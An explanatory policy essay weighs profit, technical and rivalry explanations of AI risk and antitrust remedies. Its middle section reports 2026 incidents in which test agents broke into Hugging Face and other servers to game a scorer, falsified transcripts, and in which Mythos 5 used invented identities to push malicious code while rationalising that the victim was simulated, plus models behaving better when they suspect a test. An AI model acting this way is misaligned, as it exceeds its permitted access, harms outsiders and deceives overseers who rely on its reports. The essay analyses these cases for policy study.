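# Policy remedies for AI risk when the cause is held to be profit and when it is held to be technical

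## The two diagnoses and the remedies each implies

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and voluntary agreements through which governments try to shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some legislators and campaigners want to tax these companies' earnings, break them up or change whom their directors answer to. Others want compulsory tests, licences for training or releasing a model, or a cap on the computing power that anyone may use.

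The proposals differ largely because their supporters disagree about what makes AI dangerous. The profit-centred diagnosis holds that AI is dangerous mainly because the firms building it pursue profit and market power. The technical diagnosis holds that the main danger is that no developer, whatever its motive, can reliably control or verify very capable systems. A third, the race diagnosis, blames rivalry, which leads developers, including states and non-profits, to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. People who hold these different views often campaign together, even against the same company, though they may need different laws. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes an American opposition in which some see AI as a threat to human survival while others dismiss that warning as industry hype.

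### Profit as the cause

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan E. Sanders set out the profit-centred diagnosis in full. They sort complaints about AI into two kinds. The first kind is technological, as when a model mixes up facts, misses context or falls for a stupid trick. The large developers have made headway on these problems because they chose to work on them. The second kind concerns incentives in a capitalist economy, and includes who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers lose content and revenue to it.

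Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor, which could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient. Alternatively, the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. The software is the same either way, so better engineering would not determine which happens.

Schneier and Sanders want four reforms. Companies should pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. Governments should tax profits adequately and redistribute the money, and should enforce antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and agreements between competitors. Corporations should also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in someone else's interests, to more people than their majority shareholders. Making companies pay the costs they cause is the standard remedy for what economists call an externality, a cost that one party to a transaction causes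 but people outside it bear. If a data centre's demand for power raises bills in the next town, for example, the townspeople bear a cost of a deal they had no part in. The same reasoning applies to catastrophe, because the shareholders of a company that releases a disastrous system can lose no more than they invested, and everyone else bears the remaining losses.

The same essay rejects pauses in AI research, moratoria on data centres and government screening of frontier models. It argues that such measures treat a fault of society as a fault of the technology. Schneier and Sanders also note that Chinese developers, with government backing, publish capable models for anyone to download, and they infer that an American pledge to hold back would achieve little. This last argument is a little inconsistent with the rest of their case. If a pause fails because China carries on, the obstacle is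 rivalry between states, which a tax on American profits would not remove.

They do offer an example of AI developed without the profit motive, a model called Apertus. Swiss public institutions built it on existing public computers, using hydropower and data whose licences allow such use. Apertus is good evidence that a developer with different incentives can avoid some of the harms they list, notably the taking of content, but it is not evidence about whether a public body could control a far more capable system.

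In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Schneier and Sanders quote, summed up the profit diagnosis by saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. In his view, most of what they fear is that companies will use the technology to cut costs by laying them off. He did not claim that every technology would become harmless.

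According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang made the remark when asked whether to fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI, and in a magazine article of the same period he argued that it was implausible for programs to design ever better versions of themselves. His diagnosis therefore rests partly on a forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people. If that forecast is right, the main question left is who uses AI and on whom. Someone who expects the opposite can accept everything Chiang said about layoffs and still think he has left out the largest danger.

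The journalist Garrison Lovely also blames profit, but he takes the opposite forecast seriously. His Jacobin essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) treats human extinction as a real possibility and describes the conflict as one between capitalism and humanity. He argues that nearly all the money in AI goes into making it more capable, more autonomous and more profitable. A general AI that obeyed orders would be an employer's ideal worker, since it would draw no wages and join no union. A system powerful enough to threaten people would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, so shutting it down would be about as hard as shutting down the New York Stock Exchange. In his book *Obsolete* (2026), Lovely sharpens the economic argument, claiming that the companies are building a machine that produces labour itself, so that capital invested in it puts other people out of work.

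Politicians of both American parties talk about concentrated power in similar terms. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren making nearly the same point.

Some of the better measurements in support of this view come from older and simpler algorithms. The Conversation's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) reports research on Amazon's product search. The sponsored products that shoppers clicked most were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputes the research and says it rests on limited data. If the figures are right, Amazon's system could find the best product but Amazon earned more by showing another one, so better engineering would not have helped the shopper.

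### The technical problem as the cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, hold the starkest form of the technical diagnosis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Their argument differs from Lovely's in applying to any group, not only companies. MIRI's *The Problem* says the result is the same whether a company or an army builds the system, and whether a democracy or a dictatorship does.

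MIRI's argument depends on misalignment, which means a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The Conversation's article uses the same word for the gap between a company's incentives and society's interests, an example of how the two camps talk past each other.

Long and difficult tasks require persistence. To finish a large engineering project, a program has to keep working towards the result as obstacles come up, much as a chess program keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Developers train programs to be persistent because customers will pay for it.

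Developers cannot, however, write the aim directly into the system. They run a learning algorithm that adjusts a huge network of numbers until the system behaves in ways that score well. The score measures only behaviour, and several different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served the purpose well enough until people invented junk food.

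An AI system can achieve almost any aim more easily if nobody switches it off or retrains it with a new aim. Plans that prevent both therefore serve a wrong aim just as well as a right one. A very capable system could carry out such plans, which are beyond a weak one.

Testing does not solve the developer's problem, because a system's good behavior when it has no chance of taking control is weak evidence of how it will behave when it could. MIRI expects no opportunity to learn from a failure once a system can take control.

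None of these steps depends on who owns the developer. A charity or a government ministry that trained the same system by the same methods would face the same danger. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an older essay, argues that AI systems might turn against people even if their makers built and deployed them with good intentions. The remedy therefore has little to do with corporate law. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and shut it down. It then wants them to use that ability to impose a worldwide halt.

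Profit has a place in this account because it helps to explain why anyone would try to build superintelligence. A review of the book in Lawfare points out that some company executives plan to do so and have strong profit incentives to succeed. MIRI also calls the companies' work on the problem minimal and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence ten months after announcing it. But MIRI adds that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few people could tell a sound solution from a fatal one.

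Much of the disagreement between the two diagnoses is about how hard the technical problem is. If five years of patient, well-funded work would solve it, then the danger comes from the failure to fund that work, and Lovely is close to right. But if it needs several generations of researchers, as MIRI thinks it easily could, a kinder owner would change almost nothing without also stopping development.

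The evidence on difficulty is mixed. A reader who replied to Lovely's essay objected that today's language models mostly accept correction by default, and that nobody gains from building a ruthless one. That fairly describes much everyday use. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction without aggressive government action at upwards of 90%, but this figure is a judgement and isn't based on any experiment.

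The two camps sometimes explain the same fault differently. Schneier and Sanders attribute popular models' flattery of their users to the developers' choice to train models that please. MIRI traces it to the training method, in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce whatever they rate highly. Both explanations could be true. A non-profit that trained on the same ratings would presumably get some flattery too, while a company that earns more when users stay longer has less reason to remove it.

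### Rivalry as the cause

One reader also objected to Lovely's essay on historical grounds, writing that the Soviet Union was not capitalist and built nuclear and biological weapons anyway. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did. It was also no more careful than the capitalist countries. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The same reader pointed to China, where the state sets many of the priorities for AI and directs some of the investment.

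Another reader answered that we should still expect capitalism to produce AI faster, because progress depends on amassing computing hardware, and private owners who expect to keep the returns will amass it more eagerly than officials who do not. The first reader agreed about the speed but doubted that the difference was large enough to matter. Lovely conceded that socialist societies would feel strong pressure too, but replied that a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, whereas a firm can pass the risk to the public as an externality.

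The Soviet case is strong evidence against the claim that abolishing profit would make AI safe. It does little to refute the more modest claim that profit makes things worse, because the Soviet Union was in an arms race throughout and nobody knows how it would have behaved without one. It also points to a cause missing from both of the first two diagnoses.

Competition is distinct from profit, although the two usually occur together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that a company may well have a profit motive to build safe AI, if customers demand it or the company fears regulation, and that fierce competition can distort this calculation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem in which each company cuts safety work to keep up, so all of them spend less on safety than they would prefer while their relative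 positions stay roughly the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "state-like actors" in its definition of competitive dynamics, so the competitors need not be companies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes the idea. In a simplified version of its model, two developers each decide whether to deploy a risky system or wait. Being first is worth *V* and being second is worth *L*. Deployment brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe that reduces each one's payoff by *D*. If a developer expects its rival to deploy regardless, deploying is worth *V* − *pD* and waiting is worth *L* − *pD*. The gain from deploying is therefore *V* − *L*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

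The cancellation assumes that one developer's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. If waiting lowers the probability from *p* to some smaller *q*, the gain from deploying becomes *V* − *L* − (*p* − *q*)*D*, and the prospect of a large enough catastrophe does deter deployment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two competing firms face a common hazard. The firms race forever if the risk is low and not at all if it is high, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In theory, then, fear of disaster can restrain developers, and it works better when each side can see what the other is doing and when holding back substantially lowers the risk.

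*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. The state of the competition explained their unsafe choices better than either the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company or government, but the result fits the cancelling model better than the reassuring one.

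*V* can be a monopoly, a military lead or a place in history as well as money. The race diagnosis therefore implies remedies that the other two do not, chiefly agreements that bind all the racers and checks on compliance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the pressure to hurry into three parts. The first is discounting, the ordinary preference for having things sooner, which would push even a developer with no rivals. The second is the hazard that a developer imposes on outsiders, and the third is the contest itself. A charge for the hazard would act on the second part but leave most of the contest in place unless every contestant paid it.

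### Several harms under one name

The diagnoses are harder to compare because they often explain different things. Bengio and colleagues group the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including job loss). Schneier and Sanders mostly have systemic harms in mind. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today" and dismisses the companies' rival campaigns about AI safety as mostly marketing. Yet Schneier praises Yudkowsky and Soares's book on its cover as a sober work on "very real risks". The two positions are compatible if he thinks the danger is real and the companies' talk about it is self-serving.

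Job loss follows from AI systems that work well and owners who would rather not pay wages. Concentration of power needs no malfunction either. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working exactly as intended would gradually corrode liberal democracy by amplifying the existing concentration of capital. The profit-centred diagnosis is plausible for these harms, and the technical one is nearly irrelevant. The reverse is true of loss of control. Misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses AI for fraud, hacking or making weapons, fits neither diagnosis very well, because the wrongdoer may not want money and the system may be doing just what its user asks.

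Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, use their own judgement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) to rate the risks of several possible futures. In one, private development continues under light regulation. In another, the American government takes over development in a national project and races for the lead. The risk of losing control of AI is "High" in both. The risk of misuse falls from "High" to "Low" under the national project because fewer people have access to the technology, but the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime both rise from "Mid" to "High". If these ratings are anywhere near correct, moving AI from private to government control would reduce one of these risks, leave one unchanged and increase the other two.

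Some harms have mixed causes. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviewed David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to found Britain's AI Safety Institute and now campaigns for international limits on AI. Krueger regards the technical problems as unsolved and says that no amount of money would produce a plan with a known finishing date. But he suspects that the deeper source of danger is social. People might deliberately build systems that ruthlessly maximise profit, because such systems beat their competitors. Firms that leave decisions to AI would outcompete firms that keep people in charge, and companies could end up thriving with nobody left alive to benefit. Aligning a system well would not prevent this if its owner had chosen the wrong goal.

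### A two-way test for remedies

Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes, so it makes sense to judge a remedy by how it would perform if its supporters were wrong about the cause. One way is to consider what the remedy would do in two imagined worlds. In the first, charities and ministries run every developer, so profit is no longer a motive, but no developer can reliably control or verify the systems it trains. In the second, the developers are still profit-seeking companies, but the technical problem is solved and their systems do exactly what they intend.

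Suppose a government taxes whatever Schneier and Sanders's medical practice saves by replacing doctors with an AI assistant, and pays the money to the doctors who lost their jobs. In one case, a public clinic runs the assistant and keeps all five doctors, but the assistant occasionally recommends a wrong dose with complete confidence. The tax collects nothing because no doctors were replaced, and it does nothing about the wrong doses. In the other case, the assistant is never wrong, but the owners dismiss four doctors. The tax passes part of the saving to those four and may persuade the owners to keep one or two of them.

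A government could instead replace the tax with a rule that no clinic may use an assistant until an outside examiner has tested it. In the first world, the rule prevents wrong doses to the extent that the examiner's cases resemble real patients. In the second, the assistant passes the test and the four doctors still leave. The rule may also do some damage there, because large suppliers can afford the test more easily than small ones, and the market could end up with fewer suppliers.

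The first world has no profit but may still have rivals. Two public hospitals competing for prestige could both hurry the assistant into use, so a remedy should be judged by whether it restrains rivalry or only greed. A remedy can also help by accident, as when a tax heavy enough to deter clinics from buying the assistant reduces the number of wrong doses. How much this helps depends on whether the clinic, or the world, uses the delay to fix the assistant.

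## What the AI incidents of 2026 suggest about the cause

Two AI tests went wrong in July 2026 when the systems being tested attacked outsiders. OpenAI ran one, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, ran the other. OpenAI sells AI and AISI has nothing to sell, so comparing the tests gives some evidence about whether profit makes testers careless. It gives less evidence about what makes the systems dangerous, because companies built every model that misbehaved.

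### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an AI agent (a model that works by itself over many steps) has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of what followed to a research model that the company never intended to release and that was about the same size as its commercial GPT-5.6 Sol.

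Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those 198 found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

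METR concluded that the agents broke into another company's servers mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a pass on tasks they could not solve. The agents had worked out the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had found each flag by the intended route, and they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in could not improve their score.

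The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Other agents had already broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a week later agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

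Supporters of the technical diagnosis can point out that nobody told the agents to do any of this. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. A few declined to take part. OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. The pattern fits MIRI's warning about training systems on a score. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. Developers rely on those transcripts to find out what their systems did.

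The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of this is evidence that they pursued power for its own sake. The incident is much stronger evidence for MIRI's account of how training goes wrong than for its forecast of where that leads.

Some facts also support the profit-centred diagnosis, mostly facts about what OpenAI failed to do. The company already had software that read its models' reasoning and raised an alarm. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It calculated afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Running the model in the settings used for the commercial ChatGPT product could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One internal team had already noticed the message board and some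 forbidden internet access in late May. In July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests before the people leading the response understood what had happened.

The weaker safeguards and gaps in monitoring could reflect a hurry to beat competitors, or plain carelessness. OpenAI said it used weaker safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and neither report describes anyone deciding to skip monitoring to save money or time.

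METR could not settle that question. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They received over a thousand transcripts and a great deal of help, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text points out every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The public record therefore contains a lot of evidence about the agents' reasoning but little about the managers', so the technical diagnosis may look better supported than it is.

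The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, but the incident also hurt OpenAI. It quarantined the research model, paused a major type of training on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that type. A company that foresaw all this would have switched on the monitoring out of self-interest alone.

### The government's own test

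AISI ran a similar exercise, in which agents had to penetrate a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. It ran 122 attempts with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

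In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the model was still applying pressure when it used up its computing allowance and the run ended. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on an alert person.

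AISI had made many of the same choices as OpenAI. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Mistakes in some instructions falsely suggested to the agent that no permitted solution existed, though Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI was more permissive than OpenAI in giving the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

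No shareholder stood to gain from any of this. Most of what looks like commercial haste in OpenAI's test can evidently happen in a government office too, which weakens the case that the profit motive caused OpenAI's lapses. Competition could still have contributed indirectly if it makes models improve faster, because testers then have less time to notice that their old precautions no longer work. That is speculation, though, since AISI doesn't report being rushed. In October AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, which is good advice for both companies and government bodies.

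Mythos 5 could reach a stranger's project because the test conditions were loose, but explaining why it set out to deceive the stranger requires looking at the model.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection, starting just before the model submitted its code. When a long task overflows a model's working memory, the model continues from a written summary of what it has done. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. Yet when they gave it the same information and asked it directly about continuing the attack, it usually answered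 that this would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which would be just as likely if the maintainer were a human programmer who used such an assistant. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning, sound or not, that ended in a finished task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's researchers, whom Deutscher also quotes, have a slightly different explanation. They think the model's notes and earlier steps implied that somebody had already approved what it was doing.

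The suspicion about training can support either the profit diagnosis or the technical one, since a company and a ministry would each have reason to reward an agent for finishing the job.

The motives of the two would be more likely to diverge once the developer knew of the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames its 2026 incidents on poor operational security and on two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its models, had described both tendencies. So the company knew something about these problems and kept releasing models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic did restrict Mythos 5, offering it only by invitation for defensive security work, though without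 the safety filters on the version it sold generally. This is fair evidence that companies will supply systems with known faults, but a developer afraid of falling behind might do so even if it had no shareholders.

### Same company, different models

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but that rate is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the Claude models released after Mythos 5, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

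Anthropic was a profit-seeking company with strong competitors when it made all of these models, so the profit motive alone cannot explain a fall from 60% to almost nothing. Something about the models must have changed. Perhaps Anthropic fixed its training. In that case the problem is easier than MIRI believes, and a company under commercial pressure was able and willing to deal with it, at least after an embarrassing incident. But the newer models also mentioned far more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that this was why they behaved well. If so, Anthropic may have ended up with models that behave well when they suspect a test, which is a problem the technical diagnosis predicts. Nobody outside the company has the data to decide which explanation is right.

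The low score of GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack, is another reason not to treat these figures as measures of good character. When its reasoning included a reason for stopping, that reason was usually a practical obstacle. The same was true of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A more capable model with the same dispositions would meet fewer obstacles.

### What two incidents cannot settle

AISI's case tests only whether an organisation without a profit motive examines AI more safely. Testing whether such an organisation would build AI more safely would require a model of similar ability, trained by a charity or government with no product to sell, and neither incident involved one.

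Looking at more incidents does not help much in identifying the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues cite others involving models from Google and Meta. Anthropic found four involving its own models, all in tests built by a single outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Because the incidents involve so many companies, it is hard to blame one firm's management. But these companies all want profit, train their models in broadly similar ways and compete with one another, and any of these three things could cause a fault common to all of them.

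The settings were also unusual. An OpenAI spokesperson correctly told Scientific American that AISI had tested under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Both incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned down, where the agent had been assigned to break into something and only its choice of target was in question. The 60% figure is therefore not the chance that an office assistant will attack a stranger. The figure is still relevant to policy because developers use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, sometimes with weaker protections, as OpenAI did.

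The Decoder also describes METR's proposal that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the worst of them to deeper investigation, including of the models' "motives". To tell whether the cause was the pursuit of profit or a technical problem, investigators would also need evidence of the managers' motives, including budgets, release schedules and the messages in which someone decided that a test could run unmonitored.

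### Safety promises under competition

Evidence about managers has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what companies have done to their testing and to their published safety policies.

The best-known report about testing, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), found that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, down from months. People familiar with the matter attributed this to competition. One person who had tested the older GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be right, since a week of automated testing can cover more cases than a month of testing by hand, but it is a weaker answer for behaviour that appears only after long use.

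The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, more widely as an agent. It adds that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored use. This suggests that short reviews miss problems. It isn't an example of a company cutting back on checks, because the review was new.

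Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish the document describing its safety testing until weeks later, in April. This lapse is small compared with the others.

Changes to written policies are easier to date and to read. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework and said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

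Anthropic had made the strongest safety commitments and retreated furthest from them. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for that model to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company would now delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

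These documents point more to rivalry than to profit. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's written conditions concern what other developers do, not revenue. However greedy it was, a monopolist would never meet OpenAI's condition for relaxing its rules because it would have no rivals, but a charity in the same race could easily meet it and defend itself with the reasoning of the two-developer model described earlier.

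That reading is generous because it relies on the companies' own explanation. Blaming rivals is more respectable than admitting to wanting the money, and if a firm's income depends on having the best model, every rival's release will affect its sales. Anthropic's May 2025 change had no such condition. It could have been made to meet a release date, or because the company honestly thought the old standard was too demanding. The public evidence does not show which.

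OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack is the main evidence on the other side. The company stopped valuable training without any agreement that its competitors would do the same. But it could reduce the danger that prompted the pause without their cooperation, because its own agents had been breaking into its own clusters. This was the more hopeful case of the two-developer model, in which one side's restraint lowers the risk. As long as OpenAI bore much of the damage, caution also served its commercial interest.

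## Breaking up or separating AI companies

Antimonopoly policy is meant to create competition, which could make safety worse if competition leads developers to relax their safety policies. But its supporters are mostly concerned with other harms, and some of the tools they propose would not change the number of frontier developers.

### The antimonopoly programme

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), models, and the applications that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. It uses a model that runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. A few firms dominate the lower layers, and some of them compete against their own customers in the upper layers.

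One remedy is structural separation, a rule that one company may not own two linked businesses. It is meant to prevent self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products over those of rivals who depend on it. Congress imposed such a rule on railroads in 1906. With one exception, it barred them from carrying the goods of any company in which they had a stake, because a railroad that owned a coal mine would have had a strong incentive to give rival mines worse service. An equivalent rule for AI would stop Google from owning both a cloud business and the Gemini models. Separation is fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether the company owns the forbidden business.

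Non-discrimination rules are a milder remedy that lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to serve rivals on the same terms as its own division, usually at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules for chips, cloud services, commercial data and the models themselves. The rules address refusals to deal and unfair prices, which separation alone would not prevent, because an independent cloud company could still turn a customer away. But they are harder to police than separation, because someone has to examine the company's conduct and the customers best placed to complain may be afraid to.

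Interoperability rules are meant to reduce lock-in. People change telephone companies more readily if they can keep their numbers, and a common interface would similarly let a software firm switch from OpenAI's model to Google's without much rewriting. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest making competitors use federated learning, in which many companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own systems. This would reduce the advantage the largest firms get from having the most data.

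Finally, a government can offer a public option, such as its own cloud service at a set price. That would push private companies to lower their prices and give researchers affordable computing. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the planned American version, the National AI Research Resource, could become a contract to buy computing from the same few companies. They also favor co-operatives, such as a research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and government, because any surplus would return to the users.

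The Open Markets Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against monopolies, calls for much the same in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025). It asks the American government to block harmful mergers and partnerships, regulate cloud computing as a public utility, and make companies that have abused a monopoly sell businesses such as their cloud divisions. It also raises a concern about free speech, because an organisation banned by the big cloud providers has few other places to go. Amazon cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 and the right-wing social network Parler in 2021.

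The Institute also wants public money for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and alter. Narechania and Sitaraman expect less from this, noting that Meta gave away PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and benefits because it can easily adopt what others build with it. Open-source models also raise a safety problem, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault after publication cannot recall the copies.

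Narechania and Sitaraman list high prices, poor quality, copied products, fragile supply chains, inequality and undue political influence as harms of an AI oligopoly. They do not list loss of control. They suggest that bias and invasions of privacy may come partly from market structure, which is plausible because customers who have no alternative must put up with both. The same argument is harder to make about misalignment, because a developer with ten competitors still has to train its models on a score.

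### Splitting sideways and splitting downwards

A horizontal break-up divides a company into competitors. If a court split OpenAI in two and gave each company a copy of the latest model and half the researchers and computers, the world would have one more frontier developer.

Vertical separation splits a company by layer, such as separating cloud computing from model development. If Google had to sell its cloud business, Gemini would still have one developer, and the buyer would not have to train any models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to create an AI fund also contains a separation clause.

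The argument that more competitors in the AI race mean more danger applies directly to a horizontal break-up. It applies only indirectly to vertical separation, because Narechania and Sitaraman want fair access to computing partly so that more companies can train models. If the policy worked as they hope, new developers would enter, and a few might reach the frontier. A public option or a co-operative could also add a developer. This change would be slower than a court-ordered break-up, and a regulator could monitor it.

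### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Union has taken the most forceful step so far. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to keep out other companies' AI assistants. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced a 9 June order requiring Meta to let them back in, free of charge, until the Commission finishes its antitrust investigation. According to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*, the order rests on a provisional finding that Meta dominates consumer messaging in the European Economic Area. Meta said it would appeal. The Open Markets Institute had already welcomed the Commission's early intervention and wants it to do the same throughout the AI market.

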